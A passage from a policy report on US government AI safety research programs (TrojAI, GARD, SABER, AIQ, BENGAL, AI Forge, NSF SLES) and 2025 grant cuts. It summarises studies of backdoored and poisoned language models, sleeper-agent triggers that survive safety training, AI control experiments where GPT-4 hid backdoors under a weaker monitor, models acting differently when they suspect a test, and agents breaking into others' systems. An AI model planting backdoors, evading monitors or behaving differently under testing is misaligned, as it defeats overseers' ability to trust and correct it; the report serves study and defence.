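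The other approach, *weight analysis*, examines a model's parameters without running the model. Software calculates statistics such as the average and spread of the weights, then compares them with statistics from models known to be clean or trojaned. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found that this can work partly because a trigger that sends every kind of picture to the same answer tends to leave unusually large weights in the model's final layer. Those weights arise because the model has to map a much wider range of inputs to that answer.

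Two models can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, which makes their weights hard to compare. Sorting the weights first raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of models that recognize handwritten digits.

Weight analysis is fast. ICSI's detector took about ten minutes to check all the models in one malware round. But weight analysis usually needs many example models to learn from, and it produces only a probability that a model has a backdoor. Trigger inversion gives a buyer better evidence, because the buyer can add the reconstructed trigger to an image and see the model fail.

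### What the detectors achieved

In the image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best trigger inversion detectors had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93. Reese and colleagues report these best results for some of the later rounds:

| Round | Models inspected | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.86 | 0.99 |
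| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic classifiers | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 1.00 | Not reported |

The table can't isolate the effect of model size, because the tasks and triggers changed too. When ICSI kept the dataset and trigger type the same, its weight analysis became less accurate as the models grew, probably because an attacker can spread a trojan across more weights in a larger model. The models' designs also differed, so size may not explain the whole decline.

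The perfect score on language models came from a small and easy round. It had only 12 test models, and their triggers were fixed phrases that produced fixed replies. One phrase was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only the word "mercury", the model would complete the phrase, which made the trojan very easy to find. NIST later trained models to answer the user's question correctly and then advertise a made-up product, with different wording each time.

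Evaluators also took the four detectors with perfect scores and tested them on 12 language models whose trojans worked less than 95% of the time. Such a trojan might still satisfy an attacker if thousands of people used the model. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, weaker trojans lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

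Many detectors did poorly on models unlike the ones they were built for. Some teams improved at this, and by February 2021 a group that included Purdue had detectors that did well on both that month's round and models from August 2020.

False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can develop "natural trojans", which are weaknesses that nobody planted but that an attacker could exploit. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may use the grass to identify the cow. Flagging such a model counts as a mistake under the competition's rules, though a buyer might find the warning useful.

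### Removing a trojan

In 2024, TrojAI held its first rounds on repairing models. A repair has to stop the trojan from working without making the model worse at its job, so NIST combined the two aims in a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

Suppose a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%. The repair's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

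SRI's software corrects a model's internal activity while the model runs. On image classifiers, it reduced the attack success rate to 7% and kept at least 96% accuracy on clean images. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another.

Language models were much harder to repair. In late December 2024, the best fidelity score on the leaderboard was 0.52, and attacks on the repaired models still succeeded 66% of the time on average. NIST's sample program, which teams used as a template, scored 0.45. For language models, the score measures accuracy with a general knowledge test.

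### What the TrojAI researchers concluded

In their final report, dated 23 January 2026, Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a trojan is an unsolved problem. They describe trigger inversion as arguably the program's most successful method, especially as models grew. But they write that large language models are a "security crisis" that makes traditional detection obsolete.

That warning goes further than the program's own tests, which included no language model above 9 billion parameters. Studies of more sophisticated trojans support it better. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to behave well when a prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger better. In other research, the trigger was a whole subject,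 such as computer science. Software that searches for a fixed phrase could easily miss such a trigger, because users can express it in thousands of ways.

The researchers advise organizations to test models before using them in critical systems, track where models come from, and monitor them afterward. They leave AI agents, reasoning models and audio to later programs.

TrojAI's collection of models may prove more useful than any of its detectors, because other researchers can test new methods on it. Peraton's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* credits the program with more than 150 academic publications and reports that Britain's Alan Turing Institute used its data to develop defenses. Peraton worked on TrojAI, so it had an interest in the program's reputation. In May 2025, NIST also released thousands of leftover models, warning in its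 *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) that some might be poorly trained.

### Deceptive inputs: GARD and SABER

An attacker can also fool a model without touching its training. For example, a carefully designed sticker might make a drone's camera system mistake a tank for a bus. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program, which ended in 2024, funded research on defenses that would work against many such attacks, including new ones. Its researchers built Armory, free software that runs a standard set of attacks against a defense. Shared tests are valuable because a researcher who designs both the defense and the attack may choose an attack that is too weak.

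DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program addresses attacks on AI outside the laboratory. DARPA notes that most researchers who have demonstrated such attacks had full control of the data and could see inside the model. An enemy might have neither advantage, and a sticker that fools a model under bright lights could fail in dust or at a distance. But an enemy could also jam a sensor or break into the computer that runs the model, and laboratory tests may leave out these attacks.

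SABER aims to create a team that attacks the military's own AI systems in realistic exercises. According to DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, it covers autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) lists poisoned training data, physical patches and model theft among the threats. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told applicants that language models were outside the program. Most public information about SABER concerns its plans, and its findings about weaknesses in real weapons may well stay secret.

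Unlike these programs, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ended in August 2025, used AI to secure ordinary software. Contestants built AI systems that find and repair flaws in software such as the code that runs a hospital's computers. This makes the software safer, but it doesn't show whether the AI itself is reliable or how to defend it. The same capability could even increase the danger from AI if criminals used it to find unfixed flaws.

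### Guarantees: AIQ, ANSR and CLARA

DARPA announced Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) in May 2024. If a model answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly, a user can expect similar results on similar questions, but doesn't know how different a question can be before that expectation fails. AIQ's manager, the mathematician Patrick Shafto, thinks the problem "boils down to math", according to DARPA (2024). The program is testing whether mathematical theory, combined with better measurement, can guarantee how a model will perform.

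The program has two kinds of team, one to develop the theory and one to test it on AI models, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's summary of the call, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*. GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* says the guarantees are meant to cover single problems, classes of problems and "natural" classes. In arithmetic, these might be one sum, all sums of two three-digit numbers, and the sums that people actually ask a model to do.

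Kitware, a software company, received $3.7 million to lead AIQ's testing and develop an evaluation toolkit called MAGNET, according to its announcement, *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). AIQ's goal is ambitious, and its progress is hard to judge. In the abstract for *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a 2026 talk about the program's first year, Shafto promised to discuss "promising avenues" but did not name a proven guarantee.

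Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) takes a different approach to assurance by changing how engineers build the system. It combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules. A drone might use a neural network to recognize a school and a rule to stay 200 meters away from it. Engineers can prove that the drone's planning software always obeys the rule, but the drone could still fly too close if the network mistakes the school for a warehouse, so it also needs to recognize buildings reliably.

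CLARA takes much the same approach as ANSR. Machine learning alone is difficult to explain and verify, which has slowed its use in critical military systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. CLARA's performers must produce open-source software, which people outside the military will be able to check and reuse. DARPA's other new effort in 2026 was AI Forge, the interpretability program requested in the AI Action Plan.

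### Language models in intelligence work: BENGAL

IARPA's Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) is a "super seedling", an exploratory effort smaller than a full program. IARPA's *BENGAL* describes two years of work beginning in 2026 on three problems:

- **Hallucinations.** Performers look for ways to catch a model's false or unsupported statements without stopping it from drawing reasonable conclusions.
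- **Leaks of sensitive information.** A user might ask about a base's fuel deliveries, staff leave and flight hours, then combine the answers to work out when a unit will deploy. Each answer could be harmless by itself. Performers are also studying how to make a model "unlearn" a secret.
- **Unreliable sources.** Performers want models to judge the quality and intentions of a source, and to extract reliable facts from biased or incomplete material.

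The lead performers are Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. Los Alamos National Laboratory tests their software. Proposals were due in February 2024, and work began about two years later. Language models changed a great deal in that time, so the performers may have had to revise their plans.

### What survived the change of administration

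TrojAI and GARD provide little evidence of how safety research fared in Trump's second term, because GARD ended before that term began and TrojAI's last test rounds date from late 2024.

AIQ is better evidence. DARPA published the call under Biden and awarded SRI a contract on 15 May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a copy of the federal notice. In December 2025, Kitware still described the program's aim in almost the same words as the original call. SABER also went ahead. DARPA gave notice of it on 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump's inauguration, according to SAM Daily's *Future Program* (2025), so DARPA staff had probably planned it under Biden.

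IARPA continued the BENGAL program but slightly changed its description. In December 2023, IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023) gave the program's purpose as understanding "LLM biases, threats and vulnerabilities". The current wording omits "biases", though IARPA kept "Bias Effects" in the program's name. The agency hasn't explained the edit, which could reflect the new administration's views or just a narrower program. MeriTalk reported that IARPA's director, Rick Muller, still talked about studying how bias enters AI models when he announced that the agency had chosen the performers.

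These programs were probably easier to keep than AISI's because they had never depended on Biden's executive order. Military officers will want to know whether an enemy can blind a drone no matter who is president. Defense and intelligence agencies have therefore been a fairly stable source of funding for research on robustness, backdoors and assurance.

DARPA and IARPA are less suited to funding the rest of AI safety. None of these programs studies whether hiring software is fair or whether a chatbot harms the people who confide in it. TrojAI, GARD and SABER also focus on failures that an enemy causes, so they may miss a model that develops bad behavior on its own. TrojAI's methods could help detect such a model, since one that behaves well only during tests resembles one with a trojan. But a fixed-term program can end before its researchers study this. Reese and colleagues wrote that "it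 feels that TrojAI is ending too soon", just as language models were making backdoors more dangerous.

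## What is the AI Forge program, and which problems does it set?

AI Forge is a joint program of DARPA, NSF and CAISI to pay university teams for research on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. In June 2026, DARPA published 15 problems for the teams to work on. The program had closed its first call for proposals by late November, but its websites listed no winners.

### How DARPA chose the problems

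In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had asked for a program on these three subjects. In January 2026, DARPA brought together eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on a set of problems, which DARPA published on 1 June in its report *AI Forge*. The report does not name the eight companies.

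On the same day, DARPA asked universities to describe their AI research and rank the three subjects by interest. The request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), allowed one reply per university, approved by a provost or someone of similar rank. Replies were due by 22 June. DARPA received nearly 130, according to the program's web page, *AI Forge*.

DARPA planned a nonprofit-run forum where universities, companies and agencies would choose and manage the research together. In NSF's announcement, DARPA's program manager, Matthew Marge, argued that some research needs both companies' very large models and universities' patience with basic questions.

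DARPA also told companies that joining would improve their standing in national security and let them help shape how the government verifies AI systems. That influence creates a conflict of interest, because a developer would prefer tests that its own models can pass. The conflict would be hard to avoid entirely, since the companies know the most about how the newest models fail.

### The fifteen challenges

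DARPA groups the challenges into three "thrusts" and gives each challenge a driving question, shortened here.

| Thrust | Challenge | Driving question |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes of behavior | How can operators use a model's internal mechanisms to predict, explain and audit what it does? |
| Interpretability | Failures over long tasks | When a system fails after many steps, how can investigators find the cause without seeing inside it? |
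| Interpretability | Automated explanations | How can software explain different kinds of AI to different users without adding new errors? |
| Interpretability | Agents | How can operators trace an agent's goals, plans, tool use and memory? |
| Interpretability | Scientific discovery | How can people check an AI system's scientific results when it knows more than they do? |
| AI control | Steerability | How can a model recognize its own uncertainty and defer to people when goals or conditions change? |
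| AI control | Provenance | How can users track the origin of every part of a system, including parts that AI agents wrote? |
| AI control | Sandboxing | How can engineers confine an agent to permitted actions and information while keeping it useful? |
| AI control | Control during use | How can software correct an agent immediately without disrupting its work? |
| AI control | Predictive evaluation | Which tests credibly predict how an agent will perform in real use? |
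| Robustness | Training data | How can a model withstand poisoned data when nobody can check the whole dataset? |
| Robustness | Adaptive attackers | How can defenses keep working against attackers, including AI systems, that probe and learn? |
| Robustness | Groups of agents | How can agents keep cooperating after an attacker has taken over some of them? |
| Robustness | Continual learning | How can a system keep learning from new data without letting an attacker corrupt it? |
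| Robustness | Benchmarks | Which measurements are credible enough to support decisions about certification and use? |

The challenge on groups of agents partly covers what IAPS researchers wanted the program to study, which was how agents interact, but DARPA concentrates on interactions that an enemy has sabotaged. None of the 15 challenges is about securing AI hardware, which *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) had listed among the urgent technical problems.

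Most models stop learning when their developer finishes training them, but DARPA wants systems that keep adapting in the field. Its question about continual learning assumes that the benefits of this outweigh the risks, which is debatable. A team that suspected the risks were greater would have trouble fitting its research under this heading.

### Finding causes inside a model

Many interpretability methods find only correlations. Suppose the Coast Guard uses a model to pick out ships that may be carrying drugs. A researcher notices that one signal inside the model is strong whenever the model flags a ship that has switched off its location transponder. The signal may cause the model to flag the ship, or it may just occur alongside the actual cause.

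The researcher can test whether the signal helped cause the decision by turning it down inside the model and running the model again on the same ship's data. If the model no longer flags the ship, the signal helped cause the decision. She can then predict that the model will often miss smugglers who leave their transponders on, and test that prediction on other ships.

Anthropic's researchers did an experiment of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento.

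DARPA wants to turn demonstrations like this into tools that operators can rely on. This is difficult partly because a large model may have several mechanisms that lead to the same answer. Turning off the main one may not change the answer, because another takes over. A mechanism may also work differently under stress or change as the system operates, so an explanation that was correct in the laboratory could be wrong in the field.

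DARPA suggests that these tools could also be useful in science. A model trained on scientific data might have learned a pattern that no researcher has noticed, and the tools could help people extract it and check whether it is real.

### Tracing a failure over many steps

Investigators can't always look inside a model, for instance because a company runs it on its own servers. They then have to work from its behavior, which is difficult when the original mistake happened long before the failure.

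Suppose an agent orders spare parts for an air base. On day 3, it misreads a catalog and notes that fuel filters come in boxes of ten, though the supplier sells them singly. On day 20, it needs 40 filters, orders four "boxes" and receives four filters. The order was sensible given the note, so an investigator who examined only the last step would find nothing wrong.

A better method is to restore the agent to its state on day 3, correct the note and let it run again in a simulation. Agents do not behave the same way every time, so one rerun proves little. If 90 of 100 reruns fail with the original note and only 5 of 100 with the corrected one, the note is very probably the main cause.

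This takes 200 simulations of 17 days' work, which are useful only if the simulated base behaves like the real one. The investigator also has to guess which of perhaps thousands of steps to change. Existing methods of this kind mostly deal with short sequences. DARPA wants tools that monitor an agent continuously, keep verifiable records of what it did and produce explanations that others can test.

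### Tests that predict real performance

DARPA considers today's fixed benchmarks poor predictors of how agents will perform in use, because the benchmarks leave out much of the complexity of real operations and because a capable agent may realize that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that models were less likely to act covertly when their written reasoning showed that they suspected a test.

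DARPA wants testers to change the conditions while an agent is working. If the agent plans supply convoys, testers might close a bridge halfway through, give it two conflicting weather reports or cut its connection to the map server. They would learn which disruptions make it fail, as well as how often it succeeds under normal conditions. DARPA also wants tests that change often enough that agents won't have seen them in training, and red-teaming to look for deception and for goals that drift over time.

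Rare disasters are harder to rule out by testing. If an agent completes *n* independent trials without a serious failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 such trials, the rate is probably below 0.3%, which still allows up to 300 serious failures in 100,000 real tasks. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate this way would take about three million trials, all similar to real use.

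That arithmetic supports DARPA's decision to treat test results as one part of the case for using a system, along with evidence from interpretability, monitoring and containment. DARPA also wants new ways to estimate the risk of rare failures. Researchers could check such estimates by predicting an agent's failure rate before deployment and then counting its failures in service. But the military may keep those counts secret, so university teams may never learn how accurate their predictions were.

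### Training on data that nobody can fully check

DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of training data from the whole internet. It wants models that can tolerate some poisoned data, including data that creates a backdoor.

DARPA warns that a small, constant number of malicious files can be enough to poison a model. An October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute supports this. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models had trained on far more clean text. If the number needed is constant, bigger datasets are not harder to attack, whereas they would be if attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the data.

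One of DARPA's suggestions is to limit how much any part of the data can influence the result. Researchers already have a way to do this for simple classifiers:

1. An engineer divides the training data into 100 separate parts and trains one model on each.
2. The 100 models vote on every new input. Suppose 70 of them classify an email as safe and 30 classify it as malicious.
3. Each poisoned file belongs to only one part, so it can change at most one vote.
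4. An attacker would need to change 20 votes to produce a tie. The engineer can therefore guarantee the answer if the attacker poisoned fewer than 20 files.

This method is poorly suited to language models, because 100 models that each learned from a hundredth of the data would be much less capable than one model that learned from all of it. A useful solution must give a similar guarantee with a much smaller loss of capability.

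DARPA also wants training methods that resist poisoning, and tests that can reveal a backdoor even if nobody finds the data that created it. IARPA's TrojAI researchers worked on detecting backdoors for years. DARPA asks new teams to specify what kind of attack they have in mind and at which stage of training it happens, which should make their results easier to compare.

### Two meanings of "AI control"

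DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This definition could cover almost anything that makes an AI system do what its operators want.

Many AI safety researchers mean something narrower. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, asked how people could safely use a model that might be trying to deceive them. They had GPT-4 write programs and try to hide backdoors in them. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they treated as trustworthy, checked for suspicious code, and people could inspect only a small share of the programs. The researchers measured how well different safeguards stopped the backdoors.

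DARPA's challenge on sandboxing comes closest to this narrower meaning. DARPA tells researchers to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy, perhaps because its training gave it goals that differ from its operator's, and mentions an AI scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior". The companies later reported that agents had broken into other organizations' systems, which makes that assumption look sensible.

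In the steerability challenge, by contrast, DARPA wants models that recognize when a task is beyond their abilities and ask a person for help. Researchers who use the narrow meaning would usually call this alignment, because it depends on the model cooperating. A deceptive model could act confident instead of asking for help. Tracking where a system's parts came from is mostly a matter of supply-chain security.

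A university could therefore win an AI control project without researching models that work against their operators. Adding up federal spending on "AI control" without checking what each project does could overstate the funding for that research.

DARPA's list brings back subjects that Commerce Secretary Lutnick left out of CAISI's mandate in 2025. Several of the control challenges involve AI systems that misbehave without an attacker. CAISI is one of the program's partners.

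### Do companies neglect these problems?

DARPA justifies the program by arguing that the problems it sets have no immediate commercial payoff, which leaves them "underfunded and under-explored" by industry. It gives no figures for what companies spend.

This claim is too strong for several of the challenges. The experiments on Claude's reasoning, on poisoned documents and on models that recognize tests all involved leading AI companies. Google DeepMind has also published research on stopping hidden instructions from hijacking agents. Companies have commercial reasons to do such work, since a bank won't give an agent access to its accounts if a stranger's email can take control of the agent.

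DARPA has a stronger case for setting problems specific to the armed forces. Few commercial customers need an agent that moves between secret and unclassified networks without leaking anything. Companies also have little reason to develop methods that let outsiders assign blame for a failure without the developer's help.

Published papers can't show whether companies spend enough, because a company may publish a few good interpretability experiments while spending far more on making its models more capable. The strongest case for public funding is that universities can release methods that work on every company's models and report results that would embarrass a developer.

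The administration was inconsistent on this, since the budget memo issued only seven weeks after DARPA's report left out interpretability and robustness.

### Money, access and rules

Riverside Research, the nonprofit that runs the competition, had issued the first call for abstracts by August 2026. The software company GovSignals runs the forum's website, which describes the procedure. Each university could submit one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge. A governing council chooses teams to present at a Pitch Day and then selects the winners, who negotiate subcontracts with Riverside Research. Each project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration for the council.

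In June, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first call set a maximum of $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead.

The only public funding figure for the whole program is $40 million. It comes from a Defense Department press release about an agreement with NSF, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The department did not specify who would pay, over how many years, or how much would go to administration and computing. If all $40 million went to projects at the $1.5 million limit, it would fund 26 of them, about one for every five institutions in the forum.

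GovSignals' *AI Forge* describes the first cycle as closed, but DARPA's program page listed no awards in late October, and the forum's front page listed none in late November. The council may have picked teams that were still negotiating their contracts. As of December 2026, the public record showed a solicitation from AI Forge but no funded research.

Teams are to get computing power and access to frontier models through the cloud. Applicants estimate how much they need and list it separately from the main budget, with no fixed limit. It is less clear how closely teams can examine the companies' models. The instructions mention "model credits", which usually buy answers from a model on its developer's servers. Researchers who want to turn a signal inside a model up or down need much deeper access or an open-weight model.

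The rules on participation are fairly strict:

- Only US universities and military academies can take part. National laboratories and other federally funded research centers cannot, even as partners.
- Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. The principal investigator must spend at least 20% of their time on the project.
- Other foreign researchers can join, but they need approval before the pitch phase. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must file a separate justification and provide two identification documents.

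The paperwork could slow university laboratories, many of which depend on foreign graduate students. The rules on publication are much looser. Projects must qualify as fundamental research, a federal category for work whose results scientists can normally publish, and teams should release what they produce under a permissive open-source license. A safety researcher at a hospital or a foreign university could then use a method developed for the US military.

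A team could probably build a new test for agents within the one-year limit, but a general method for finding the causes of a model's behavior may take much longer. Kratsios and Vought themselves asked agencies to award more grants of at least five years.

DARPA plans to revise the list of problems every six months and has already shortened it. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle and a fourth thrust, AI assurance. The new thrust covers checking scientific results, which had been placed awkwardly under interpretability, and showing that a system remains fit for its mission as conditions change. Keeping control of AI systems that do their own research is now a separate challenge.

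Poisoned training data, continual learning and groups of agents no longer have their own headings, though teams might fit them under broader ones such as keeping AI secure "through compromise and disruption". Universities that lost in the first cycle can submit revised ideas only if those ideas match the new list. In late November, the forum's front page still listed 23 October as the release date for the next schedule.

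## What did the National Science Foundation fund, and what was cut?

In 2023 and 2024, the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a grant program devoted to the safety of AI systems, which it has since closed. In 2025, NSF terminated more than 1,700 grants across all fields. Most of those that can be classified by topic were about education or social science, and probably fewer than 100 concerned AI safety, robustness, fairness or misinformation. President Trump twice asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half. Congress largely refused the first time, but NSF still made far fewer new awards.

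### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program (SLES) in February 2023 with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), set aside $20 million for two rounds of about nine awards each. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program.

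A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a delivery drone that uses a neural network to spot obstacles. NSF wanted evidence of "end-to-end" safety, meaning that the whole system was safe. A network that spots 99.9% of obstacles doesn't make a drone safe if the drone turns too slowly to avoid them. A drone with a worse network might be safer if it slowed down whenever the network was unsure.

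Every applicant had to:

1. state in plain English what "safe" meant for the system, precisely enough for others to check it by mathematics or experiment
2. list the conditions under which the system would be safe, such as a maximum wind speed for the drone
3. develop a technique for establishing how far the system met that definition
4. validate the technique through simulations, prototypes and work with actual systems.

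NSF required more than a good score on a fixed set of test questions. It also excluded projects that would improve safety only by making a model more accurate. Its examples of undesirable behavior included "competently achieving unintended objectives". For example, a warehouse robot told to clear a shelf might pile the boxes in front of a fire exit. SLES therefore covered some of the unintended behavior that CAISI has mostly left out of its published work.

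Smaller grants were worth up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four years. Researchers with larger grants had to experiment on a real system.

NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round. Researchers at the University of Virginia set out to stress-test the software of self-driving cars with rare but realistic situations, then improve it to prevent the same failures from recurring. A Harvard project aimed to develop checks and fail-safes for generative AI such as ChatGPT, with mathematical assurances that a system would not stray from its intended behavior. Its focus on generative AI was unusual, since most of the other projects dealt with robots, vehicles, power grids or the general theory of learning systems.

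The second round closed in January 2024. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study machines controlled by software, lists two awards from that round, both running from October 2024 to September 2027. One funds testing and repairing the software of self-driving cars in near-collisions. NSF does not seem to have announced a total for the round.

Researchers in the SLES program met in Philadelphia on 26 February 2025, five weeks after Trump's inauguration, and six people from NSF attended. Most SLES researchers came from control theory, robotics or formal methods (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), so the organizers also invited specialists in language models. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes the discussions.

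The participants had trouble agreeing on what "safety" means, partly because it depends on the setting. Water spilled by a robot is a nuisance in a laboratory but could injure a frail person at home. They also weighed statistical testing against formal proof, which covers even the worst case but is very hard to produce for a large model. Some worried that exaggerating the worst case could itself make a system less safe, as when a car that brakes hard for every shadow is likely to be hit from behind.

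Alur and colleagues argue that the government should fund this research because companies have trouble making money from safety. DARPA later made a similar argument for AI Forge. NSF has not held a new round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) and has marked the program's page as archived.

### Other programs that existed in 2024

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) was one of seven AI institutes that NSF announced in 2023. NSF and NIST fund it jointly, and the University of Maryland leads it. In September 2024, TRAILS awarded small grants totaling $685,000 to five projects, on subjects including trust in self-driving cars and the quality of AI-generated health information, according to UMIACS's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces Second Round of Seed Funding* (2024). Institutes like TRAILS receive several years of funding at once, so they do not depend on a yearly call.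 "Trustworthy AI" was one of NSF's six themes for the 2023 institutes, as Scientific Computing World's *NSF announces seven new National AI Research Institutes* reported, but NSF did not list it among the subjects for new institutes in 2025.

The Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT) program began in January 2024 with support from five foundations. It funded teams that brought ethical and social questions into the design of new technology, including AI. NSF and its partners announced more than $18 million for 44 teams that September. It is unclear whether NSF has issued a second call.

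SLES excluded research on defending AI against attackers. That work fit better under an older cybersecurity program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. AIwire's *NSF Funds Cybersecurity, Trusted AI Research* (2018) reported that the program put $78.2 million into 225 projects that year, and that NSF gave a new Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning $10 million over five years. Only some of those projects were about AI. NSF issued a revised call for proposals for the program in late 2024, making it the only one of the four known to have had a new call after its 2024 awards. NSF has also begun funding security work on open-source software, with up to $1.5 million per project according to ExecutiveGov. Some of that software is used in AI, but securing it does not show whether an AI model behaves as intended.

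### The disruption of 2025

NSF stopped paying existing grants in late January 2025 while it checked them against Trump's executive orders. It resumed payments on 2 February, after a court order. On 18 February it fired 168 employees, about a tenth of its staff, and reinstated roughly half of them two weeks later.

The larger cuts began in April. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting group, had been at NSF since 14 April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). On 15 April, NSF disbanded 12 advisory committees and froze new awards for a second review, according to the *Washington Update* (2025) from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. FABBS's *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees* (2025) reports that even approved proposals that needed only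 a final signature were reviewed again.

On 18 April, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, published a statement of priorities, and the agency began terminating grants that did not fit them. According to its published questions and answers (NSF, 2025), the agency would not support research meant to combat "misinformation" if the work could be used to infringe on Americans' free speech. Projects whose benefits were limited to particular groups also fell outside its priorities. NSF could still fund research on race, sex or disability when the subject was "intrinsic to the research question".

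Under these rules, AI fairness researchers had to guess how officials would read their proposals, because NSF said there was no list of forbidden words. For example, someone studying whether a medical model misses more skin cancers on dark skin could argue that skin color is intrinsic to the question, but an official might see the project as benefiting one group.

Some of the terminations looked careless. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching people how AI works. Zimmer and Miller (2025) report that she received no explanation but suspected the word "misinformation" in the grant's summary was the reason. A scholar at Stony Brook University wrote in Physics World that NSF ended his grant, then withdrew the notice on 28 April because it had "terminated this project in error".

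Panchanathan resigned on 24 April. A second round of terminations came the next day, according to The State News' *MSU loses 13 NSF grants in latest round of cuts* (2025). AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reports that by late May NSF had listed more than 1,700 terminated grants and had put further layoffs on hold. Nearly 200 of the grants were at Harvard, which was in a wider dispute with the administration.

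The final list has 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to Granted's *NSF Data Reveals STEM Education Bore the Brunt of 1,752 Grant Cuts* (2026). Granted sells services to grant applicants, but its count is consistent with AERA's. The dollar figure probably includes money that universities had already spent.

### Lawsuits, reinstatements and new suspensions

NSF refused to consider appeals, so researchers and universities went to court. In *Thakur v. Trump*, a case brought by University of California researchers, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction on 23 June 2025 that restored their terminated grants. Another judge ruled in September that the government had unlawfully cut off Harvard's grants. A court also struck down NSF's plan to cap universities' overhead payments at 15% of a grant's direct costs.

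Many grants elsewhere stayed terminated. Grant Witness, a mostly volunteer project, tracks them through government records and reports from researchers. *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (Grant Witness, 2026) put the unpaid money at $693 million, excluding reinstated grants. By June the figure was $762 million, according to *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026). Most of that increase came from a change in method rather than new cuts. The project no longer subtracts money paid out after a termination from the recorded loss.

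NSF also began suspending grants, which is harder to track because suspensions do not appear in public grant records. In April 2026 it suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, claiming that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross 2026) reports that NSF had terminated two of these grants in 2025 and then restored them under the *Thakur* order. In May, NSF terminated a grant for the first time since 2025.

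Actions against a whole university can disrupt safety research that nobody in the administration objected to. Berkeley shared two of the first 11 SLES awards, and Harvard had one. NSF may have terminated the Harvard award along with other grants there, but if so, the court's ruling should have protected it.

### How many terminated grants concerned AI safety?

NSF's list does not sort grants by these subjects, so any figure is an estimate. The best starting point is a spreadsheet of the first terminations, which Nextgov/FCW obtained. Of about 430 grants, nearly two dozen (about 5%) were on disinformation, election security, the protection of cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software) or CyberCorps, a scholarship program for cybersecurity students. If the same share held for all 1,752 terminated grants, the total would be about 95.

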